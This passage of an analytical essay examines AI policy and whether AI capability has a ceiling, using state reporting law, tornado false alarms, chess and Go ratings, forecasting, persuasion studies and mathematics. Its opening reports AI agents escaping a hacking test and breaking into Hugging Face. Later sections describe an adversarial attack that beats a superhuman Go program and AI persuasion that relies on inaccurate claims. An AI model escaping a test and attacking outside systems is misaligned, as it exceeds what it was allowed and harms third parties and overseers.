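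California's AI safety law did not require a report of the first major incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED explains that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) had described part of this gap ten months earlier, noting that companies had to report hacking only if it caused physical harm.

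The public found out because the two companies chose to disclose the attack. This poses a problem for Rinehart's view that detection matters more than prevention, because a government that relies on detection needs good reporting rules before an incident happens.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills and so is not neutral, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nobody can test that claim. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret it, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

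Newsom's later actions are better evidence. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses. The first two closely resemble requirements in SB 1047, which he had vetoed. OpenAI, which had opposed that bill, now wants SB 53 strengthened. Newsom's objection to the threshold was reasonable in 2024, but audits of the largest models would have been useful even if the bill didn't cover some smaller ones. The veto made a modest law easier to pass, and it delayed the start of mandatory audits by at least two years.

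### How much false alarms reduce later response

Tornado warnings provide the most data on false alarms, because about three quarters of them in the United States are false. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed households within a month of severe weather. When a county's share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household took some protective action were about 18% lower. That would be the difference between, for example, 70% of households acting and about 66%. The researchers urge considerable caution about this result. Households' impressions of how common false alarms were did not predict what they did, so the mechanism is unclear.

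Even a small drop in response to warnings can be deadly. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that actual false-alarm rates in the southeastern US did not predict whether people protected themselves.

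Counties differ in many ways besides their false alarms, so a randomised experiment is useful. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), people in Britain decided over ten rounds how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. One group received false alarms in nearly half the early rounds, and the control group in about one in seven. The first group later paid less when warned, but this effect was small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast. Another experiment, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), found that slightly fewer false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed advice, but adding a probability helped.

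AI policy has far fewer alarms than tornado forecasting, so each one may matter more. Suppose a false alarm makes a government ten percentage points less likely to act on a later warning about a separate danger. If that danger also has a 0.3 chance of being real, and ignoring it would cost the government an extra 90 if it is, the lost credibility adds an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.3 × 90 = 2.7. In the worked example, committing has a 0.7 chance of proving to be a false alarm, so its expected cost rises from 10 to 11.9, still far below the 30 expected from never committing.

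Stating a probability also suits AI warnings, because an early warning looks the same as a false one for years. If 2028 passes without incident, "a one-in-ten chance by 2028" will remain much more credible than "too dangerous to release".

### Sorting measures by the cost of error

How much an unnecessary commitment costs depends on the measure's full cost and how much of it people can avoid or recover once they discover the mistake. The table applies the earlier formula for acting now or waiting, again with a 0.3 chance of a high ceiling and a loss of 100. It assumes that a cheap measure costs 1, a costly one costs 20, and a reversible one returns 80% of its cost if it proves unnecessary.

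| Kind of measure | Example | Chance of being late that justifies acting now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap and reversible | Releasing a model in stages | 0.5% |
| Cheap and lasting | Developing a prototype of verification hardware | 2.4% |
| Costly and reversible | A joint pause that members can end early | 12% |
| Costly and lasting | Replacing chips in data centres worldwide | 58% |

The percentages depend on the invented costs, but the ordering is useful. A costly measure that people can stop early needs much less justification than one whose whole cost is unrecoverable. Verification hardware belongs in two rows, because states can develop it fairly cheaply before they decide whether to install it everywhere. A computation threshold is easy to write but tends to last, and a power to update it moves it up a row. A pause moves down a row if a rival keeps training, because whoever paused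 may never catch up.

Reversible measures have a drawback, since whoever can cancel a mistaken measure can also cancel a necessary one. The Biden order and the companies' promises to pause were both easy to undo.

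## What chess and Go engines show about ceilings

Board games can provide evidence about the ceiling. Computers overtook the best chess players in the late 1990s and the best Go players around 2017, so there are years of data on progress since then. In a few simpler games, researchers can compare an AI with perfect play.

### How Elo ratings work

Chess organisations measure playing strength on a scale invented by the physicist Arpad Elo, and people who test chess engines (programs that play chess) use the same formula. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. When player A, with rating *r*(A), meets player B, with rating *r*(B), A's expected score is

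1 / (1 + 10^((*r*(B) − *r*(A))/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. Only rating differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any prediction.

The formula predicts an average score but not the mix of wins, draws and losses behind it. A score of 0.64 could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 28 wins and 72 draws. To simulate tournaments, FIDE, the world chess federation, needs extra terms for draws and White's advantage. Its *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) estimates these terms from 7.7 million human games.

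Draws limit how high a rating can go. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Suppose an engine draws a share *d* of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player's lead is then

400 × log₁₀((2 − *d*)/*d*)

which is 191 points if the engine draws half its games, 35 if it draws 90%, and 7 if it draws 98%. Once an engine rarely loses, even a perfect opponent can't get far ahead of it.

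In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that no person or machine will ever exceed an Elo rating of about 4,000. Friedel co-founded the chess software company ChessBase, but the number is his opinion, supported by a ChatGPT conversation instead of data. One reader had extrapolated from draw rates around 2010 and put the limit at 3,700–3,800. An old test of the engine Komodo, discussed in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, pointed to the same range.

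All these numbers depend on the rating list. Version 17.1 of Stockfish, the leading engine, is rated 3,524 for short games on the Computer Chess Index (2026) and 3,792 on the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers. In Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, Stockfish 18 had reached 4,103 by February, according to *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026).

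### Why a rating curve flattens

From version 12 in 2020 to version 18 in January 2026, Stockfish gained 227 points on the Computer Chess Index in short games but only 135 in very long ones. The smaller gain could mean that engines with plenty of time are close to perfect play. It could also be that draws hide real differences between versions, or that the engines face only opponents that share their weaknesses.

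Draws are common. They make up 45.9% of the nearly two million games on CCRL's blitz list, which covers engines of very mixed strength, and 64.5% of the 243,600 games in *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025). To reveal differences in strength that draws can hide, testers use unbalanced openings, which give one side a large advantage from the start. Two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, and the better one can win the pair by winning from the favoured side and drawing from the other.

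*Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's test results, compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14, which is three years older. Each row below is based on about 36,000 pairs of games per setting. The last column gives the points Stockfish 14 gained when testers raised its thinking time from four to eight times its opponent's.

| Openings | Time per player | Stockfish 17's lead at equal time | Pairs it won for each pair it lost | Stockfish 14's gain from doubled time |
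| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 10 seconds | 108 | 31 | 26 |
| Balanced | 1 minute | 72 | 103 | 12 |
| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 165 | 65 | 59 |
| Unbalanced | 1 minute | 164 | 156 | 42 |

From balanced openings, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 is a third smaller in the slower games because more of them are draws. Its superiority also becomes more consistent, with 103 pairs of games won for each one lost, up from 31, even though the smaller lead could suggest that both engines are converging on perfect play. From unbalanced openings, its lead barely changes. To match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time in the short games and about 16 times as much in the longer ones, although the second figure is an extrapolation.

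The table also bears on an old argument about how much engines gain from more computing power. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) put the gain from doubling an engine's hardware at 30–60 points. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claims that top engines now gain almost nothing, but other testers, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, suspected that draws caused much of the decline. The Stockfish data mostly support those testers. From unbalanced openings, doubling the time adds 59 points in the short games and 42 in the slower ones, so returns diminish, but much less than balanced openings suggest.

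Some measurements exaggerate the decline for other reasons. In fastgm's *Elo gain by core doubling*, Komodo 14 gained 78 Elo points when it went from one processor thread to two, but only 4 when it went from 64 to 128. The computer had only 64 cores, so the last doubling of threads didn't double its computing power. Going from 32 to 64 threads still added 33 points.

Results from unbalanced openings are also biased, because testers choose those openings to magnify differences between engines. The results show that engines still differ in strength, but those differences would seldom change the outcome of an ordinary game.

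Endgame tablebases are databases that give perfect moves for every position with at most a certain number of pieces (*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, 2016). An engine that already played these endings perfectly would gain nothing by consulting them. In the Stockfish project's tests, six-piece tablebases added 14–17 rating points to versions 6 to 11 but only 2.7 to version 15. Stockfish therefore seems close to perfect in simple endings, at least as measured by its results against other engines.

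With more pieces on the board there is no such standard, but known mistakes show that engines still have room to improve:

- In *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Stockfish 14 rates a move by Stockfish 8 as a blunder, although Stockfish 8 was already far stronger than any person.
- *Chess AI* (2021) describes a forced checkmate that Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, missed after searching 60 million positions. Stockfish found it after about 500 million.
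- *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a fortress, a position where the side with more pieces can't break through. A beginner can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White.
- *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) finds errors without knowing the right answer, by looking for evaluations that logically contradict each other.

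Such positions may be too rare to make an engine lose many games. Each new version of Stockfish still beats the last, which is better evidence that engines have room to improve. The announcement of Stockfish 18 reports a gain of up to 46 points over version 17. The announcement of Stockfish 19 reports up to 44 more, with over three times as many game pairs won as lost, which would have been impossible if version 18 played perfectly.

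The remaining possibility is a closed pool, in which engines play only each other. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out that engine lists, human ratings and private test ladders are separate communities that happen to use the same units. If all the engines in a pool have the same blind spot, none of them will exploit it and the ratings won't reveal it. This worry is realistic because even the rivals Stockfish and Leela are not fully independent: Stockfish's developers use a Leela network to score its training positions. Shared blind spots can be tested for by bringing in an outside opponent, such as a perfect player or one trained to find weaknesses.

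### Games in which researchers can recognise perfect play

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AI models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The models learned by playing against themselves, using the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. In this method, a neural network suggests moves, a search improves on them, and the network learns from the improved moves. Hex has no draws, and the program MoHex plays it perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and measure how far below it each model was.

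On every board size from 3×3 to 9×9, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation until it levelled off at perfect play. A model with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the time. The win rate would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven and widened the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 points.

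Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. They rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. In both games, playing strength, whose logarithm gives the Elo rating, grew as the 0.55 power of training computation, or 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase. That is less than half the rate in Hex. Strength also rose steadily with network size, and in Connect Four this trend broke only when the players were within about ten Elo points of a perfect solver.

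A steady trend therefore gave almost no warning that the ceiling was near. Someone who saw only the first half of these curves could not have told whether the ceiling was 200 points away or 2,000. The researchers could tell that the plateau was perfect play only because they could compare it with a solver, and no such solver exists for most human work.

A scaling curve can also turn down well below the ceiling. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of increasing size on checkers and on Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. Playing strength rose with network size up to a point, then fell. In these games, many openings lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The largest networks became better at those positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more. Oware programs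 trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the decline came from the training method and not from reaching perfect play.

The gains from extra thinking time can also shrink long before play is perfect. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small chess network trained from scratch in 2.5 days on eight graphics processors. With 100 searches per move, it reached 2,456 on a scale based on Stockfish 13. Three successive tenfold increases in searches added 469, 189 and 137 points, for a final rating of 3,251. The network played versions of Stockfish with tightly limited search, and the full engine is much stronger, so this slowdown doesn't mark the limit of chess. Part of the slowdown may come from running up to 16 searches at once in the largest tests, because each search then chooses a path without the others' results.

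### How large a head start people need

Ratings are a poor measure of how far engines are ahead of people, because engines and people rarely play each other. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* compares a rating of about 3,700 for Stockfish with the human record of 2,882. If the two ratings are comparable, Stockfish's expected score is 0.99, but a short match could not show whether the true figure was 0.99 or 0.9999.

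Handicap games are more informative because they reduce the engine's advantage until the person has a chance. Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in November 2020 after starting two pawns down. Versions of Leela trained for handicap chess have since beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, which players usually value at about three pawns. In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones before the game starts. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the world's top players, and won. Few such games have been played, and many were fast, which favours the machine.

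Greater skill can make up for only a limited disadvantage at the start. A careful grandmaster with plenty of time should beat any engine that starts without its queen, even one that plays far better.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo whose network it could query, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move.

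The adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late. Otherwise the adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97% win rate would put it about 600 points above KataGo, which beats professionals. No set of ratings can fit all these results, because the Elo system assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one.

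The weakness has been hard to remove. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training, running repeated rounds of attack and defence, and switching to a different type of neural network. The first defence produced a program that never lost to the original adversary, but new versions of the ring attack beat all three defended programs.

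KataGo was therefore much further from perfect play than its record against people and other programs suggested. The attack also shows that an AI can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness they can exploit. Human experts used the ring attack to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, but they had learned it from an adversary that had played a huge number of practice games against an opponent that never changed. People trying to contain a dangerous AI might get no practice, and the AI might learn from their attempts.

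### From games to general ability

The case for a low general ceiling starts with diminishing returns in chess. Increases in computing power that once added hundreds of rating points now change few results in ordinary games. AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, yet it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, which suggests that human experts already understood much of what matters. And a large enough material advantage defeats any amount of skill. If the rest of life resembles chess, people who control most of the world's money, factories and weapons could keep control over a much more intelligent AI.

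But the rules of chess create much of this ceiling. Both players start with equal armies, see the whole board and can usually reach a draw by playing safely. Neither can invent a new piece, recruit an ally or make a thousand copies of itself. An AI outside a game might do all three, so it could reduce the material advantage that protects the grandmaster. Larger games also seem to leave more room for skill. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, while in Hex each increase in board size adds about 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play. Jones didn't measure where people are in that range, so the result doesn't show that headroom over people grows at the same rate.

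The real world also has obstacles that chess and Go lack. Information is missing, luck matters, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. These obstacles could make superior intelligence less useful than it is in those games.

Even if chess has a low ceiling, engines can still reliably beat people. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an engine's win rate, which can't exceed 100%, from its playing strength, which may keep growing. Chess engines reached the win-rate limit against people long ago, and a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion. Further gains in strength make almost no difference to a human opponent. If a safety measure's danger level is the point at which AI reliably beats people who are trying to stop it, the measure is necessary even if the ceiling is only somewhat above human ability.

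Games are weaker evidence about how fast AI will pass through the human range. Grace noted that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner to champion and suggested that general AI might also progress gradually. Braun's system went from random moves to far above the human record, on its own scale, in 2.5 days. That was a single training run that built on decades of research, so it doesn't refute Grace's history. But it shows that once a method exists, a developer's system can cross the whole human range before a government has time to respond.

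Likelihood ratios give a rough idea of how much this evidence should change a reader's mind. The earlier prior that AI's practical advantage can exceed the danger level was 0.3. The rules of chess would flatten its rating curve whether or not the general ceiling is low, so the flattening is only weak evidence, perhaps 1.2 times as likely if the ceiling is low. That would lower the 0.3 to about 0.26. However, machines easily passed the best people in both chess and Go, which is evidence for a high ceiling. If human experts were generally close to the best possible performance, it should have been visible in two games that people had studied for centuries. This result is perhaps 1.5 times as likely if the general ceiling is high, which by itself would raise the 0.3 to about 0.39.

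The two ratios combine to about 0.35. Both are judgments, and a reader who already knew that computers beat people at chess and Go has probably included most of this evidence in the prior. In the worked example, cancelling the commitment would take a ratio of about 3.9 in favour of a low ceiling, and nothing in the record of these games supports a ratio near that.

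## Ceilings in prediction, persuasion and mathematics

How far AI can surpass people in a field depends on whether extra intelligence can overcome the obstacles people face there. Chess players need only reason well, but most work outside games has other limits too. Weather forecasters lack exact measurements of a chaotic atmosphere, and campaigners talk to people who may not want to change their minds. Mathematics is closer to chess, because its main obstacle is the difficulty of the reasoning.

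### How errors limit prediction

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially until a forecast is no better than a guess from past averages. If the error doubles every *d* days, starts at size *e* and makes the forecast useless at size *L*, the forecast lasts for

*d* × log₂(*L*/*e*)

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every day and starts at a thousandth of the size that would make the forecast useless. Ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand, so the forecast is useful for about ten days. Making the initial measurements ten times as accurate adds only 3.3 days. Forecasting a month ahead would take measurements a million times as accurate as the original ones.

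In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that this limit would apply even to a mind with unlimited computing power. Every instrument has finite precision, and chaos can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty into visible differences surprisingly fast. There may therefore be little room to improve on people's long-range weather forecasts, because nobody can make them well. A superintelligence could still predict the statistics of some chaotic systems, as climate scientists do. Heninger and Johnson also found that single neurons can behave chaotically. If the whole brain does too, which is unknown, some human behaviour would be unpredictable, making people harder for an AI to manipulate.

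A limit on prediction need not be close to human performance. Kaj Sotala made this point several years earlier in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, and a 2016 draft of that paper gives the best evidence for it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had concluded that long-term political forecasting was "simply impossible", because experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. A forecasting tournament then identified "superforecasters", who predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did at 100 days. They also beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. The experts' failure was therefore poor evidence of what the best people could do, although Kahneman and Klein may still be right about the long term, since most of the superforecasters' questions covered less than a year.

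The draft also claimed that limits on prediction hardly restrict AI in practice. The later version's abstract leaves this out and concludes only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, a conclusion the evidence supports better.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Since the 1960s, most meteorologists have thought that detailed forecasts can't work beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this with GraphCast, a weather model trained on past data. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the initial weather conditions given to the model until its forecast best matched what happened next. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill for 33 days.

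No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method uses later weather to find the right starting point. Some of the improvement also came from cancelling GraphCast's faults. At four days, the adjusted starting points cut the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in another model, Pangu-Weather. The improvement in Pangu-Weather suggests that part of the adjustment corrected real errors in the original starting points.

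Forecasts were still chaotic in Vonich and Hakim's experiments. When they ran GraphCast from slightly different starting points, the differences doubled about once a day. They suggest that the longer forecasts were possible because errors in small-scale weather may disturb large patterns less than meteorologists thought. If so, the accepted limit on weather forecasting, the textbook example of a hard ceiling, was about half the true limit, though nobody yet knows how to make real forecasts that far ahead.

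### AI against the best human forecasters

Nobody can calculate the limit for forecasting wars and elections, so researchers compare AI with superforecasters. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that AI was about a year behind and projected that it would catch up in November. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had likely caught up by July. Several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters on ForecastBench, and one from the company Cassi AI ranked above their median on questions taken from prediction markets.

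Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are still being compared with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for the autumn. Dominus (2026) also points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters receive the current market price on market questions, so anyone can score well by copying it. Of 527 human and AI forecasters, 442 did worse than the price and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, so their similar scores may mean only that both stayed near the price.

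A better comparison has people and machines answer the same new questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes such a comparison on the forecasting platform Metaculus, between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is far too small to show which side was better. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

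Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Some papers tested AI on events that had already happened, which *AI forecasting in 2026* describes as error-prone because information about the answers can leak in. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) bases his belief that AI already forecasts better than the best people partly on profits that company founders told him about. One said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. Founders who had lost money would have had less reason to mention it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is close to matching the best people, though a year earlier he thought it couldn't compete with them. However, he works with an AI forecasting company.

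If top forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots should now stop improving at about the forecasters' level. If not, the bots should become clearly better than them, perhaps within a year. One season of near-equal results fits both possibilities, because bots that will overtake people have to match them first.

### How far AI can persuade people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, tested what makes a model more persuasive in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. A typical conversation moved people's ratings 9.4 points further than those of a control group.

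Bigger models were more persuasive, but with steeply diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points, so each extra point took about four times as much computation. Post-training, the training after the initial stage, mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. On the trend for model size, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain that much.

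The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. AI could therefore become more persuasive even if models stopped growing, and a cap on training computation would do little to prevent that. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point.

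The most persuasive approach was to give people a lot of information, but some of it was inaccurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

By 2026 AI could persuade people better than experts could in written conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect on agreement, measured on a 100-point scale relative to a non-political chat.

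| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it produced no statistically significant improvement. The AI's lead over champion debaters came from making more arguments rather than noticeably better ones. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 almost at once. The number of checkable claims per conversation then fell from about 37 to 12.

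People's resistance became apparent later, when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The study also included only people who had agreed to take part, and most voters won't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

Persuading people to act seems to be a separate skill from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI asked people to sign real petitions, and in the second of two experiments it raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed,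 whereas the additional signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. AI's influence over behaviour could therefore rise even if its measured effect on opinions plateaus.

Several comparisons suggest that AI is also more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven leading models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had spent seven years fundraising for the charity.

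### What mathematicians believed about limits

Mathematicians can sometimes prove where a ceiling is, which shows whether experts were right about it. Two results from 2026 are especially useful because many experts were wrong about them, in opposite directions.

Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, called matrices, takes about *n*³ steps by the method taught in schools. Mathematicians want the smallest exponent that can replace the 3. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected that 2 was achievable. The best known exponent was 2.376 in 1990 and had fallen only to 2.371 by 2024. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes how AI settled the question. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since proved the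 result again. In November it added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The record barely moved for 34 years because the methods people knew had reached their limits, and AI then got past those limits. But only about a third of the improvement that optimists hoped for was possible. For matrices with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of operations by a factor of 3, while lowering it to 2 would have cut them by a factor of 30. Someone following the record in 2024 could not have known that a large improvement was available, or that a hard limit lay just beyond it.

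The other result concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that involves setting *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero, so doubling the number of switches always doubles the exponent. Researchers had relied on this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers found simpler proofs within days. The *o*(*n*) in the title of Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If it grew like √*n*, quadrupling the number of switches would only double the exponent.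 3-SAT may still be very hard, because nobody has settled whether it can be solved in polynomial time.

Two famous cases show that a long plateau can end and a widely used assumption can turn out to be false, even in a field with exact definitions and thousands of careful specialists. Beliefs about limits in politics or biology, where nobody can prove a lower bound, deserve less confidence. Two cases can't establish how often experts misjudge limits, and proofs that confirm a believed limit get less attention.

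AI systems are also nearing the maximum score on tests of mathematical ability. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems that people had already solved in 12 pages or fewer. The best system solved nine, two more than its predecessor solved on the previous set, and each problem was solved by at least one system. Scores on a test like this will next plateau because systems have run out of questions to solve. Spending more money still improves results somewhat. OpenAI's model on its own solved seven problems for $36, while the best system, which was built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888.

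### The claim that people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect to find few real-world tasks in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many tasks, they think, the world's randomness causes "irreducible error", and trained people are already close to that limit. They make two testable predictions: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

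If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI would not be much more capable than people who use AI, so people could control it with audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and limits on what each system may access. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising, but think that society can stop them from turning into power. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this approach resilience, meaning that society stays able to adapt. On this view, a halt to training would sacrifice a great deal to prevent something that less drastic controls could handle.

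Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but humans lead by only 0.26 points, so it could still fail. Their prediction about persuasion is harder to judge. The experiment with canvassers doesn't refute it, because they had already dismissed tests based on small charitable gifts on the grounds that people often give to charity voluntarily. But they also wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most fields, and the human debaters lost because they were slow.

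*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects to comparing AI with "people acting with the help of AI", because any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. In chess, a person working with an engine could once beat an engine playing alone, but by about 2013 the person added nothing. The reply also cites protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier methods were responsible for error that had looked irreducible. The reply is less convincing on persuasion, where it cites people who harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, because those cases don't compare AI with a trained human manipulator.

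AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the policy conclusion, including the claim that control is enough without making AI share human goals. This seems to be the more important disagreement. Even if nobody can forecast elections better than a superforecaster, an AI might still be far better than people at finding software flaws or designing a pathogen, because those tasks depend much more on reasoning and experiment. The argument for modest controls works only if people are near the limit in the dangerous fields, and evidence from forecasting and persuasion can't establish that.

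### Gaining an advantage after each field has flattened

How far a plateau generalises depends on its cause. Chaos limits every plan that relies on the same forecast, whoever makes the plan, and an audience's limited attention restricts every campaign aimed at it. But the long standstill in matrix multiplication came from the limits of the methods people knew, so it was not evidence about other fields, or even about what was possible in matrix multiplication.

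Reacting quickly can often make up for some of the prediction that chaos rules out. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a forecast of next month's weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Similarly, an AI that couldn't predict how a government would respond might still prepare for several responses and react within minutes.

Sotala uses Bostrom's three categories of superintelligence. A *quality* superintelligence thinks better than people, a *speed* superintelligence thinks faster, and a *collective* superintelligence consists of many minds working together. Even if quality plateaus, AI could still become superintelligent in the other two ways. When slowed to human pace, the AI in the debating experiment only tied with the champions. But a campaign could run thousands of copies of it at once, and there are very few champion debaters.

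Copying helps much less when all the copies make the same mistakes. If each forecast has an error variance of 1 and the errors of any two copies have a correlation *r*, the average of *n* copies has a variance of

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

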